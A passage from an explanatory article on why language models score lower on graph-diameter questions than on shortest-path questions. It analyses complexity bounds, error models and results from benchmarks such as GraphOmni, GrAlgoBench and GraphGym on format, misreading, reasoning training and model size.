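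A careful solver can sometimes also save work by searching from a central node to limit how large the diameter can be. In the eight-node example, a search from D finds H at distance 3 and everything else within 2. Any two nodes can be joined by going through D, so no pair is more than 3 + 2 = 5 apart. A search from A then finds H at distance 5, so the diameter is 5, and the solver has needed two searches instead of eight. This relies on a well-placed centre and some luck. In a dense graph, if a search from the centre finds several nodes at distance 2 and none farther, the solver knows only that the diameter is at most 4 and still has to find out whether it is 2, 3 or 4.

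Telling a diameter of 2 from a diameter of 3 is also the hard case in theory. *Approximating the diameter of a graph* (Roditty and Vassilevska Williams, 2012) showed that a method for telling them apart in time much faster than quadratic in the number of edges would disprove the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). SETH is a widely used conjecture about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

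Part of their proof turns a search for a dominating set into a diameter question. A set of nodes dominates a graph if every node is in the set or has a neighbour in it. They build a new graph whose nodes are the original nodes plus one node for every small set. They join each set to the original nodes it fails to dominate, and join all the original nodes to one another. If two sets both fail to dominate some node, they share that node as a neighbour and are 2 edges apart. If the two sets together dominate every node, they have no neighbour in common and are 3 edges apart. To tell whether the diameter is 2 or 3, a solver has to find out whether any two of an enormous number of sets together dominate the original graph.

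In October 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a weaker conjecture than SETH, is false, and Anthropic then released its own proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that SETH is therefore false as well. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later. The theorem about the diameter is still correct, but it is no longer evidence against a fast algorithm, because such an algorithm would only imply that SETH is false, which is already known.

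The same limit also follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, as *Approximation and Fixed Parameter Subquadratic Algorithms for Radius and Diameter* (2015) points out. The problem is to decide whether a collection of n lists of 0s and 1s contains two that never have a 1 in the same place. The conjecture is that this takes close to n² steps once the lists are somewhat longer than log n. *When Shall We k Meet Again?* (2026) gives the exact statement. SETH implies the conjecture, but the conjecture doesn't imply SETH, so the conjecture could still be true even though it has lost one of the main reasons for believing it.

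One reason to think that a fast method is impossible is gone, but that does not supply a fast method. *New Diameter Approximations via Distance Oracle Techniques* (April 2026) still described it as a big open problem whether finding the exact diameter requires finding all the distances. Some faster methods exist for dense graphs. For unweighted ones, matrix multiplication finds the diameter in about n^ω steps, where ω is a constant. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI has proved ω to be exactly 9/4. For weighted graphs, the method in Vassilevska Williams (2026), *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, finds all the distances in about n^2.9995 steps, slightly fewer than the textbook n³.

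These advances concern how work grows on very large graphs, so they would be of little use to a model writing out steps for 27 nodes. Estimating the diameter also takes less work than computing it exactly, but a benchmark counts an estimate of 4 as wrong when the diameter is 5. Roditty and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm, for example, finds a value between about two thirds of the diameter and the diameter itself in roughly m√n steps, for n nodes and m edges.

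### What would prove each answer

One entry is enough to prove that an edge exists, but proving that it doesn't exist requires checking one entry of an adjacency matrix, one line of an adjacency list, or an entire edge list.

A distance takes two arguments. The path B–D–E–F proves that B and F are at most 3 edges apart. To prove that no shorter path exists, a solver can label every node with its distance from B:

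| Node | B | A | D | C | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

No edge joins two nodes whose labels differ by more than 1. Each step along a path can raise the label by at most 1, so getting from label 0 to label 3 takes at least three steps. Checking this means looking at each of the nine edges once.

To show that the diameter is 5, a solver needs a similar argument that A and H are 5 apart, and also a proof that none of the other 27 pairs is farther apart. The distances from D happen to provide that proof here, but in other graphs a solver may have to search from nearly every node.

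This makes a wrong diameter hard to notice. Suppose a model overlooks the pair A and H and answers 4, giving A–B–D–E–F as its evidence. That is a shortest path between A and F, so rechecking every line wouldn't reveal the mistake, which is that the model never considered A and H. When a model gets a shortest path wrong, it can at least look again for a shorter route between the same two nodes.

### If each reading can go wrong

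A simple model of error shows why longer work might lower accuracy. Suppose that a language model reads each entry correctly 99.9% of the time, that its errors are independent and that any error ruins the answer. For the graph with 27 nodes and 78 edges, the chances of an error-free computation are

- one search: 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 86%
- a search from every node: 0.999⁴²¹² ≈ 1.5%.

To have an 86% chance of getting the diameter right as well, the model would have to make errors 27 times less often, or about once in 27,000 readings.

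We can test this model against the GraphOmni scores for graphs with 20–30 nodes. If a language model's shortest-path score is its chance of completing one search, its predicted diameter score is that chance raised to the 27th power.

| Model | Shortest path (%) | Predicted diameter (%) | Actual diameter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.6 | 3.8 | 34.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 3.1 | 56.7 |
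| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 0.04 | 45.6 |

The predictions are far too low. They should be even lower, because a shortest-path question rarely takes a full search. Always answering 2 could explain some of the difference, but not Claude's 56.7%.

The models probably don't run all the searches that finding a diameter requires. Claude averaged fewer than 300 tokens per answer on the benchmark, and a graph of 27 nodes has 351 distances. If its diameter answers were about that short, it can't have written out every distance. Claude also gave a correct breadth-first search order only 26.8% of the time, yet it often got the diameter right on graphs of similar size. It must have checked a few pairs of nodes that looked far apart, used a bound or guessed from the general look of the graph.

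The 99.9% figure is also only an assumption. Feng and colleagues' small networks learned to write some chains of about 500 tokens. To finish 99% of such chains without an error, a network can make no more than about one error in 50,000 tokens. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model will probably make several errors on a graph that is hard for it and none on the next. When errors cluster this way, more graphs are error-free than the formula predicts.

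Many errors are also harmless. In the eight-node example, the eight searches read 144 entries. If a solver skips one entry, and a search that misses some nodes reports the farthest node it did find, only 6 of the 144 possible omissions change the final answer, each time from 5 to 6. For example, if the search from A misses H, the search from H still finds A at distance 5. Inventing one entry in one search never changes the answer, because it can only shorten distances in that search, and at least one other search still finds a distance of 5.

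Three of the possible omissions change the distance from B to F. If every reading is equally likely to go wrong, a rare omission is therefore only about twice as likely to change the diameter as to change that distance, even though finding the diameter takes eight searches.

This protection disappears if the solver misreads the graph at the start and uses the wrong version in every search. Leaving out B–D forces every route from B to go through A and C, so B and H are 6 apart and the diameter becomes 6. Inventing an edge D–G shortens the route to H and lowers the diameter to 4. A solver can misread a single pair of nodes in 28 ways, by missing one of the 9 edges or inventing one of the 19 that don't exist. The table shows how many of these errors change the answer to each question.

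| Question | Errors that change the answer (of 28) |
|---|---|
| Does an edge join C and D? | 1 |
| Does any path join A and H? | 2 |
| What is the distance from B to F? | 8 |
| How many triangles are there? | 11 |
| What is the diameter? | 21 |
| How many edges are there? | 28 |

Missing an edge changes the diameter in 5 of the 9 cases. Three of these omissions raise it to 6, and the other two split the graph in half or cut off H. Inventing an edge lowers the diameter in 16 of the 19 cases.

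A misread edge can explain a wrong diameter, but sensitivity to misreading doesn't by itself explain why some tasks are harder than others. The order in this table partly matches the order of difficulty, with edge existence the least sensitive and the diameter among the most. But the edge count is the most sensitive, and every model did much better on it than on diameter in the benchmark from Guo and colleagues. Triangle counting is less sensitive than the diameter here, yet models usually do worse on it.

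The example is also sparse, so most of its edges have no good substitute. In a dense random graph, where two nodes usually have several neighbours in common, a model can misread several edges and still correctly answer 2.

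## Do models misread the graph or fail to carry out the algorithm?

Models both misread graphs and fail to carry out algorithms, and the published error counts can't fully separate the two. Models rarely seem to choose the wrong method. More often they start a sensible search and then leave out an edge, lose count or skip a node. Some of these mistakes probably come from misreading, since a model's score can change by 30 points when the same graph is written in a different format. In other cases the model couldn't answer because the graph didn't fit in the prompt.

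### Knowing what to compute

Some models in GraphOmni sometimes confused the diameter with the length of the longest path. A model that did this regularly would score badly, because a dense random graph with 27 nodes nearly always has a path through all of them, and the model would answer 26 where the right answer is usually 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 56.7% of diameters right on graphs of 20–30 nodes, so it can't have made this mistake very often.

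Some tests prevent the confusion by defining the term, as Zhang and colleagues do in the diameter prompts of their benchmark, GrAlgoBench. One example has eight entities from DBpedia and 12 relationships between them. The entity Clickteam has an edge only to Paris and is 3 edges away from Seine-et-Marne and from three places in that department. No pair is farther apart, so the diameter is 3.

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduces GraphGym, which provides a broader check on whether models understand the question. Each of the benchmark's 202 tasks has two versions, one in the language of graph theory and one as a real-world story that never mentions graphs. Sixteen models answering in text averaged 29.7% on the first version and 28.1% on the second, so recognising the problem behind the story was evidently not the main difficulty.

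Nor did it help much to tell the models how to solve the problem. In another GraphGym experiment, the prompt began with up to three entries from a collection of algorithm descriptions and worked examples:

| Model | Without entries | With entries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.2% | 19.6% |

If models failed mainly because they didn't know a suitable algorithm, these gains should have been larger. But the automatic search that chose the entries sometimes chose badly, especially for programming-contest problems told as stories.

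Algorithm descriptions tended to help with BFS order and diameter in GraphOmni, but this is weak evidence that the models lacked the concept. The descriptions may have taught them the method or only prompted them to write out steps they already knew. Some of GraphOmni's algorithm prompts also include five solved examples, which could help either way.

### Labelling the mistakes

The most detailed error count comes from GrAlgoBench. Zhang and colleagues chose nine tasks and sorted them by the kind of algorithm that models tended to use:

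| Class | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration (checking every candidate) | Highest degree of any node | Triangle with the largest total node weight | Largest clique |
| Exploration (searching outwards) | Number of paths from the root of a tree to its leaves with a total weight above a threshold | Number of nodes within k steps of a given node ("Distance-k") | Diameter |
| Intuition (taking the best-looking step each time) | Largest subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours | Minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of edges that joins all the nodes | Node that can reach the fewest others within a given distance |

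Each task has 50 graphs in each of six size groups, from 8–15 nodes to 121–160. Zhang and colleagues extracted them from real networks, including city streets, airline routes and links between Wikipedia articles.

The researchers classified the mistakes by collecting responses with wrong final answers and splitting them into paragraphs. The language model Qwen2.5 72B grouped the paragraphs into longer sections, and a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave each section one or more error labels. Three postgraduate students with experience of competitive programming checked a sample and agreed with the labels.

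These are the results for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, on the exploration tasks:

| Label | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Wrong update of the working state, omitted step, or misjudged condition | 35.3% |
| Selection | Wrong or inefficient algorithm | 5.5% |
| Graph memorisation | Missing, invented or misremembered nodes and edges | Just over 21% |
| Redundancy | Needless repetition | 37.7% |

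The four shares add up to about 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of all the labels. A single long response can receive many labels, so Qwen3-32B didn't necessarily make execution errors on 35.3% of the questions. The table also combines the diameter with the two other exploration tasks.

Redundancy isn't really a mistake. Zhang and colleagues define it as a flaw in responses with correct answers, although they labelled only responses with wrong answers. If redundancy labels are excluded, execution accounts for about 57% of the remaining labels, graph memorisation for 34% and selection for 9%.

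When the same model ran with its reasoning mode off, graph memorisation accounted for up to 42.6% of its labels. Reasoning may have helped the model make fewer mistakes with the edges. But reasoning also adds redundancy labels, which lower the share of every other label even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

### Three wrong answers

Examples that Zhang and colleagues print show how uncertain the line between execution and memory is. In all three, Qwen3-32B chose a reasonable method.

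The first question is how many of 15 London streets are exactly four steps from Westwell Road Approach. The model ran BFS correctly for three levels. It then listed the neighbours of Ellison Road but left out Cleveland Road, the only street at distance 4, so it answered 0 instead of 1. This one mistake received three labels: a graph-memorisation error for the missing edge, an omission for not following it, and a misjudged condition for concluding that nothing was left. The last two count as execution errors, although both follow from the first.

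In the second example, the model had to find a minimum spanning tree for 50 streets in Sydney. It correctly chose Kruskal's algorithm, which adds edges from the lightest to the heaviest and skips any that would close a cycle. But it kept miscounting the edges. The prompt lists six edges of weight 4, and the model found four in its first attempt and five in its last. Missing these edges is labeled a "graph memorization error", but missing an edge of weight 5 in the same way is labeled an "omission", which counts as an execution error.

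In the third question, the model has to find the heaviest triangle among 12 Wikipedia articles. The right answer is 23, from Italy (9), Manuel Dallan (8) and October 15 (6). The model found this triangle twice but set it aside both times as already counted, and its final answer was 21. This bookkeeping error isn't labelled. The printed labels mark two false triangles as graph-memorisation errors, but their totals were 19 and 18, so they couldn't have changed the answer.

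The labeling can therefore count one missed edge as several execution errors, and it can leave out the execution error that made the answer wrong. The low share for choosing the wrong algorithm is much more reliable than the split between execution and memory errors, because a reader can usually see which algorithm a response follows.

The word "memory" is also a little misleading, because a model can attend to the prompt each time it writes a new token. When the model left out Cleveland Road, the edge was still at the start of the list. More accurately, the model failed to find the edge when it was needed. Many memory errors are therefore hard to distinguish from misreading.

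### Different answers to the same question

Asking a model the same question several times gives another clue. Zhang and colleagues collected eight responses per question from most models. When the task was to find the diameter of graphs with 51–80 nodes, they found that Qwen3-32B gave at least one right response for 90% of questions, but its most common answer was right for 23%.

If a model had the wrong idea of a diameter, or always misread the same edge, it would tend to fail in all eight attempts. Here it nearly always got at least one right, so its mistakes must have varied from one attempt to the next. That is what occasional slips would produce, but so would guessing. A model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would get at least one of eight attempts right with probability

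1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%.

This may also explain a result that puzzled Zhang and colleagues. On graphs of this size, QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, scored 87% on diameter but only 63% on Distance-k, which needs just one search. They suggest that diameter appears more often in training data. But both scores count a question as solved if any of eight attempts is correct. Scoring only the most common answer reverses the order, with 37% on diameter and 43% on Distance-k. A model has a good chance of guessing a diameter in eight tries.

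Reasoning models also check their own work, but the checks seldom find mistakes. In most of the cases that Zhang and colleagues examined, fewer than 30% of the checks found an earlier mistake, and many just repeated earlier steps. The low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the checks failed, because a correct step contains no mistake to find. In the spanning-tree example, a check did find a missed edge, but the model then started again and missed others.

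### Copying a graph exactly

GraphGym tests more directly whether models read the graph correctly. The prompt contains the whole graph, and the model has to write a program that rebuilds it and solves the problem. Averaged over 15 models, the rebuilt graph matched the original exactly in 54.5% of cases. The test demands more than reading the graph correctly, so its failure rate can overstate how often models misread graphs.

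One wrong edge is enough to make a model fail. GraphGym's 100-node graphs have an average of 881 edges. If a model copied each edge correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would copy a whole graph of that size correctly only 41% of the time.

The test requires writing as well as reading, so a model can fail it without misunderstanding anything. When the graph nearly filled the prompt, some models tried to copy all of it into the program and hit their output limit partway through. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped the copying and wrote only the function that solves the problem.

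That function receives a separate score, and the benchmark's own code supplies the correct graph when it runs. The two scores don't go together very closely:

| Model | Graph rebuilt exactly | Function gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 48.0% |
| o4-mini | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 23.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 26.6% |

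The two columns also seem to cover different sets of questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced no usable program for 31% of the questions, mostly those with the largest graphs, so its 88.4% can't be based on all the questions.

On graphs of 10 nodes, models wrote working functions about equally often when the graph was in the prompt (73.0%) and when it was in a separate file (72.7%), so a short edge list in the prompt did not make this kind of answer worse. These results, including the 54.5% figure, don't measure how accurately a model reads the graph while it works out a diameter in words.

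### One graph, several formats

If a model does better when the same graph appears in another format, neither the concept nor the correct answer can explain the difference. GT Bench tests the effect of format systematically. Xu, Wang and colleagues combined 24 problems with different kinds of graph, such as sparse graphs, dense graphs and trees, to make 44 settings. They wrote each of the 26,400 questions in natural language, in more structured language, as an adjacency list and as an adjacency matrix. The models had to answer the resulting 105,600 prompts without running code.

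On connectivity in sparse graphs, accuracy ranged from 60.5% with the worst format to 89.1% with the best. Matrices worked best on dense graphs, natural language on sparse graphs, and structured language on trees.

Such differences can arise without misreading, because the format also changes how much work an algorithm takes. Suppose a solver runs one BFS on a graph of 27 nodes and 78 edges. With an adjacency list, it reads each node's neighbours once, 156 entries in all. With an edge list, it looks through all 78 edges for each of the 27 nodes. With a matrix, it reads 27 rows of 27 digits.

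| Format | Items to look through, 78 edges | Items to look through, 175 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency list | 156 | 350 |
| Adjacency matrix | 729 | 729 |
| Edge list | 2,106 | 4,725 |

A language model can use attention to pick out the entries that mention a node, without scanning the whole list in order. But with an edge list, it still has to gather those entries from many places without missing any. As the table shows, a matrix stays the same size however many edges the graph has, which may be one reason matrices suit dense graphs.

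The order of the edges matters as well, although it means nothing to the graph. This is the eight-node example in its original order and then shuffled:

```
(A, B) (A, C) (B, D) (C, D) (D, E) (E, F) (E, G) (F, G) (G, H)
(G, H) (E, F) (C, D) (A, B) (F, G) (D, E) (A, C) (E, G) (B, D)
```

In the first list, the edges of a shortest path from A to H are the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth, so a reader can follow the path from left to right. In the second, the same edges are the fourth, ninth, sixth, eighth and first. This order makes the path harder for a transformer to follow, because each position can draw only on the positions before it.

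According to Xu, Wang and colleagues, several earlier studies found effects of this kind:

- Firooz and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy falls as related facts move farther apart in the text.
- Chu and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling the nodes and edges could take a model from strong performance to nearly random.
- Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of edge order depends on the task.
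- Herbst and colleagues (2025) found that answers also changed when they gave the nodes new labels, and that training a model on graph tasks could make this sensitivity worse.

Relabelling the nodes is a particularly clean test because it changes neither the graph nor the amount of work. A solver that follows the edges correctly should give an equivalent answer whatever the labels are.

### Does format matter for reasoning models?

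Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite. They tested Qwen3-32B with four formats and found its performance largely independent of the choice of format, in their description, but their figures don't support this very well. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of questions with at least one correct attempt, and the second is the percentage for which the most common answer was right.

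| Task and size | Edge list | Edge list with numbered nodes | Table of edges | Adjacency list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-k, 8–15 nodes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Distance-k, 16–30 nodes | 100 / 83.3 | 100 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 100 / 96.7 |
| Distance-k, 31–50 nodes | 93.3 / 66.7 | 96.7 / 83.3 | 86.7 / 76.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Spanning tree, 8–15 nodes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
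| Spanning tree, 16–30 nodes | 96.7 / 83.3 | 96.7 / 83.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 | 100 / 86.7 |
| Spanning tree, 31–50 nodes | 23.3 / 13.3 | 53.3 / 26.7 | 53.3 / 13.3 | 23.3 / 3.3 |

On the smallest graphs, the model got everything right, so format could make no difference. On graphs of 31–50 nodes, its Distance-k score, based on its most common answer to each question, ranged from 66.7% with an edge list to 100% with an adjacency list. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per cell, so this is the difference between 20 and 30 right answers, which is too large to dismiss as chance. The gap is also about as large as the range on GT Bench.

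The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe similar results. Graph size explains part of it, because format can't matter much when the graphs are small enough for a model to get nearly everything right. The scoring method explains another part, because counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct hides much of the effect of format on Distance-k, where the scores range only from 86.7% to 100%.

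The effect of format probably also depends on the model's strength. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that it was weaker in the strongest reasoning models, though it didn't disappear. These are not the strongest models of late 2026, and nothing here shows how much format affects those newer models on graphs of this size.

The task also matters. The adjacency list was the best format for Distance-k, which requires looking up neighbours, but it had no such advantage for the spanning tree, which Kruskal's algorithm finds by taking the edges in order of weight. A table with one edge per row may be easier to start from for that task.

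Xu, Wang and colleagues also built a system that picks a graph format for each question, then breaks the solution into smaller steps for an unmodified language model to carry out. With Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 69.1% on the easier questions and from 33.0% to 41.5% on the harder ones. On the easier questions, breaking up the solution added 7.0 points over choosing the format alone. If that comparison also used Phi-4, choosing the format added about 8.6 points, so making the graph easier to read and making the algorithm easier to follow helped by similar amounts.

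### The same graph with longer names

A larger graph usually means both a longer prompt and a longer calculation. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by lengthening the node names in 50 fixed graphs, each with 80 nodes and 200 edges. The prompts grew from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, while the number of steps in the algorithm stayed the same.

On the heaviest-triangle task, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 100% to 22%, and the score of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 68% to 10%. A question counted as correct if any of several attempts was right, so at full length DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt on 78% of the questions. The test also covered Distance-k and one other task, but not the diameter.

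This is strong evidence that length alone can ruin performance, but weaker evidence of misreading, because long names also make the answer longer. A prompt of this kind mentions about 480 names, 80 in the list of nodes and 400 in the edges, so at 64,000 tokens each name is roughly 130 tokens long.

Zhang and colleagues generally limited responses to 32,768 tokens. If they did so here, a model could write only about 250 full names, too few to copy the edge list even once. It could abbreviate the names, but then it would have to keep track of which name each abbreviation stood for.

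The names in this test are far longer than those in ordinary benchmarks, but shortening names of ordinary length may also help. When Qwen3-32B received numbers instead of street names, its Distance-k score on graphs of 31–50 nodes, based on its most common answer, rose from 66.7% to 83.3%.

### Questions with no answer

Some of the largest falls in accuracy come from questions where the model gave no usable answer, for example because the prompt was too long for it to accept, rather than from misreading the graph or carrying out the algorithm incorrectly. GraphGym's main scores count these questions as wrong. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* also gives scores that leave them out. The table shows both sets of scores for o4-mini, answering in text.

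| Nodes | All questions | Only questions with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% | 58.0% |
| 10,000 | 20.2% | 58.7% |

o4-mini's accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed between 100 and 10,000 nodes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since graphs with 10,000 nodes must be sparse to fit into a prompt and may come from easier tasks. But most of the fall in the main score beyond 100 nodes comes from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

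Some of those questions apparently had no graph. Each size should have 404 questions, two for each of the 202 tasks, but the benchmark has graphs of 1,000 nodes for only 186 tasks and graphs of 10,000 nodes for only 118. That leaves 32 and 168 questions without a graph. When o4-mini had to write programs that read the graph from a file, it failed exactly 32 and 168 questions at these sizes, and several other models had the same numbers. If the main scores count the questions without graphs as wrong, even a perfect model couldn't score above 58% at 10,000 nodes.

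The marking program can also mark correct answers wrong. Qwen2.5 72B scored lower in text than the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, 12.7% against 16.2%. The GraphGym paper looks at answers to its longest prompts and suggests that the larger model tends to write long, hedged explanations, while the smaller one more reliably puts a short answer where the marking program expects it. GraphOmni's marking has a similar weakness because it searches for set phrases such as "the diameter is".

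### Misreading and the gap between tasks

Format alone can't explain why models do worse on diameter questions than on others. Guo and colleagues used only edge lists, and GraphOmni averages its shortest-path and diameter scores over the same seven formats, yet both benchmarks show large gaps between tasks.

Misreading could still contribute to the gap, because some questions require more reading than others. A model can answer an edge-existence question by finding one entry, but to carry out a search it needs the complete list of neighbours for one node after another. GPT-4o-mini's much lower score for listing neighbours on GraphQA suggests that this is harder.

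The eight-node example gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. If a model's only mistake were to misread one pair of nodes at the start, it would get the diameter wrong about 2.6 times as often as the distance from B to F (21 cases against 8). Applying that ratio to the GraphOmni scores for 20–30 nodes gives:

| Model | Shortest path (%) | Diameter, if misreading were the only cause (%) | Actual diameter (%) |
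|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9 | 68 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 34 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 88.6 | 70 | 34.6 |

These figures are much closer to the scores than the earlier prediction of less than 4%, which was based on each search having its own chance of failing. The ratio comes from one small, sparse graph and would differ for other graphs, so the agreement for Claude and GPT-4o may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that a moderate rate of misreading could produce a large gap between the two tasks, even if the model carried out every search perfectly. For o4-mini, it explains only half of the lost accuracy, so the model must also have made other mistakes or not searched from enough nodes.

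## Do larger models, reasoning training or fine-tuning close the gap?

Larger models and reasoning training both raise diameter scores, and some models do as well on diameter as on shortest path for graphs of up to ten nodes. The gap usually remains on larger graphs. Reasoning training tends to help more than size alone, but in one direct comparison it made no difference to diameter accuracy on graphs with more than 50 nodes. Training on graph problems works very well for some tasks and poorly for others.

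### Larger models

GraphOmni includes two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It also includes Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model about as large as the smaller Qwen2.5. These are the percentages of right answers that Xu and colleagues report:

| Model | Shortest path, 5–10 nodes | Diameter, 5–10 nodes | Shortest path, 20–30 nodes | Diameter, 20–30 nodes |
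|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.5 | 45.1 | 28.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.0 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.7 | 77.6 | 64.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 37.4 | 54.7 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 64.0 | 75.0 | 45.6 |

On the larger graphs, the 72B model got 29.6% of diameters right, nearly twice the 7B model's score. But its shortest-path score was 44 points higher than the 7B model's, so the gap between the two tasks grew from 13 points to 43. Always answering 2 would probably score about 25% on diameter, so the extra size may have done little more than bring the model up to the level of a good guess.

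By contrast, the gap narrowed from 40 points for GPT-4o-mini to 29 for GPT-4o, which scored 31 points higher on diameter and 20 points higher on shortest path. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and they may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it does show that a stronger model needn't have a wider gap.

Xu and colleagues conclude from the three Qwen models that size mainly helps with easier problems, while reasoning training helps more with the hardest. The triangle-counting results fit this conclusion well. On graphs of 20–30 nodes, the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 4.5%, the 72B version 4.7%, and the reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, 19.5%. The shortest-path results don't fit, because the extra size helped as much on the largest graphs as on the smallest, and the 72B model beat Qwen3 8B at every graph size. Qwen3 also belongs to a later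 generation than Qwen2.5, so reasoning training isn't the only difference between them.

GrAlgoBench shows more clearly how model size and reasoning training work together. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with two Qwen models of the same sizes that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by R1. The table shows how often each model's most common answer was right on the exploration tasks, which are diameter, Distance-k and a path-counting task on trees.

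| Nodes | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | R1-trained 7B | R1-trained 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 29% | 42% | 47% | 96% |
| 16–30 | 13% | 18% | 14% | 73% |
| 31–50 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| 51–80 | 11% | 6% | 7% | 23% |

Without the R1 training, the larger model did somewhat better than the 7B model on the smallest graphs and no better on graphs of more than 30 nodes. When both models had the training, the larger one led by 59 points on graphs of 16–30 nodes and by 41 points on graphs of 31–50 nodes. The training barely helped the 7B model on graphs of more than 15 nodes. A model seems to need both enough capacity to carry out each step reliably and training that gets it to write enough steps.

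Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32B models and no reasoning training, scored 13% on graphs of 31–50 nodes and 0% on graphs of 51–80.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing different models always leaves some doubt about what caused the difference. Qwen3-32B avoids most of this problem because users can turn its reasoning mode off. For graphs of 31–80 nodes, Zhang and colleagues also give a separate score for each task. This table again shows how often the most common answer was right:

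| Task | 31–50 nodes, off | 31–50 nodes, on | 51–80 nodes, off | 51–80 nodes, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths in a tree | 58% | 98% | 7% | 77% |
| Distance-k | 32% | 66% | 27% | 47% |
| Diameter | 20% | 48% | 23% | 23% |

(GrAlgoBench doesn't ask for a shortest path between two given nodes. Distance-k is the closest equivalent, since it takes one breadth-first search.)

Reasoning more than doubled the diameter score on graphs of 31–50 nodes but made no difference to it on graphs of 51–80 nodes. On these larger graphs, reasoning raised the tree score by 70 points and the Distance-k score by 20, and the average for the three tasks rose from 16% to 51%. A reader who saw only that average would probably conclude that reasoning had helped with the diameter too.

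The sample is small (a score of 23% appears to mean 7 right answers out of 30), so a real difference of 10 or even 20 points could have gone unnoticed. The table also doesn't show that reasoning raised the share of diameter questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts from 60% to 90%. More varied guesses could explain this increase.

Other models had similar trouble on graphs of this size. Qwen2.5 32B found 7% of the diameters, its R1-trained counterpart found 20%, and none of the models with separate scores got above 37%. Reasoning training seems to help, but from a very low starting point.

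### Why did o4-mini score below Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o4-mini by 22 points on diameters of graphs with 20–30 nodes, the result hardest to reconcile with the idea that reasoning closes the gap. Across all graph sizes, o4-mini averaged 1,839 reasoning tokens per diameter question, while Claude averaged 236 tokens.

A limit on output length could explain this if it cut off o4-mini's longest calculations. Xu and colleagues list no such limit in their model settings, but o4-mini's visible answers, averaged over all six tasks, shrank from 144 tokens on the smallest graphs to 70 on the largest. Missing answers would lower the average, but so would shorter ones, so the drop is only a reason to check whether answers were cut off.

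More likely, o4-mini tried to calculate the diameter and Claude estimated it. For each size group, the table compares the two models' scores with the number of entries that a search from every node has to read in a typical graph.

| Graph | Entries to read | o4-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes, 12 edges | About 190 | 98.9% | 83.7% |
| 15 nodes, 35 edges | About 1,050 | 72.8% | 71.2% |
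| 27 nodes, 78 edges | About 4,200 | 34.6% | 56.7% |

The work grows about 22-fold from the first row to the last, but o4-mini's reasoning only doubled in length, from an average of 842 tokens to 1,661 over all the tasks. Its reasoning was long enough to search from every node in the smallest graphs but not in the largest, and its accuracy fell accordingly. Claude's answers were long enough for a full calculation only on the smallest graphs, but its accuracy fell more slowly.

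The results on real graphs are consistent with this. Half of those graphs were molecules, in which each atom has only a few bonds. A search therefore has fewer edges to read, but the diameter is usually larger and harder to guess. That should favor a model that calculates over one that estimates, and o4-mini did lead Claude by 21 points on the real graphs. Xu and colleagues don't give separate scores for the molecules, so this explanation is still a guess.

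The choice of format may also have lowered o4-mini's scores. Each GraphOmni score is an average over seven formats, and o4-mini's accuracy varied widely between them, at least on BFS order. On graphs of 20–30 nodes, it got 54% right with adjacency lists and 13% with adjacency matrices. Qwen2.5 72B got 42% right with adjacency lists, more than o4-mini's average of 32% over all formats. At least for this task, giving a weaker model an easier format can help more than switching to a stronger model.

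### How accuracy changes on larger graphs

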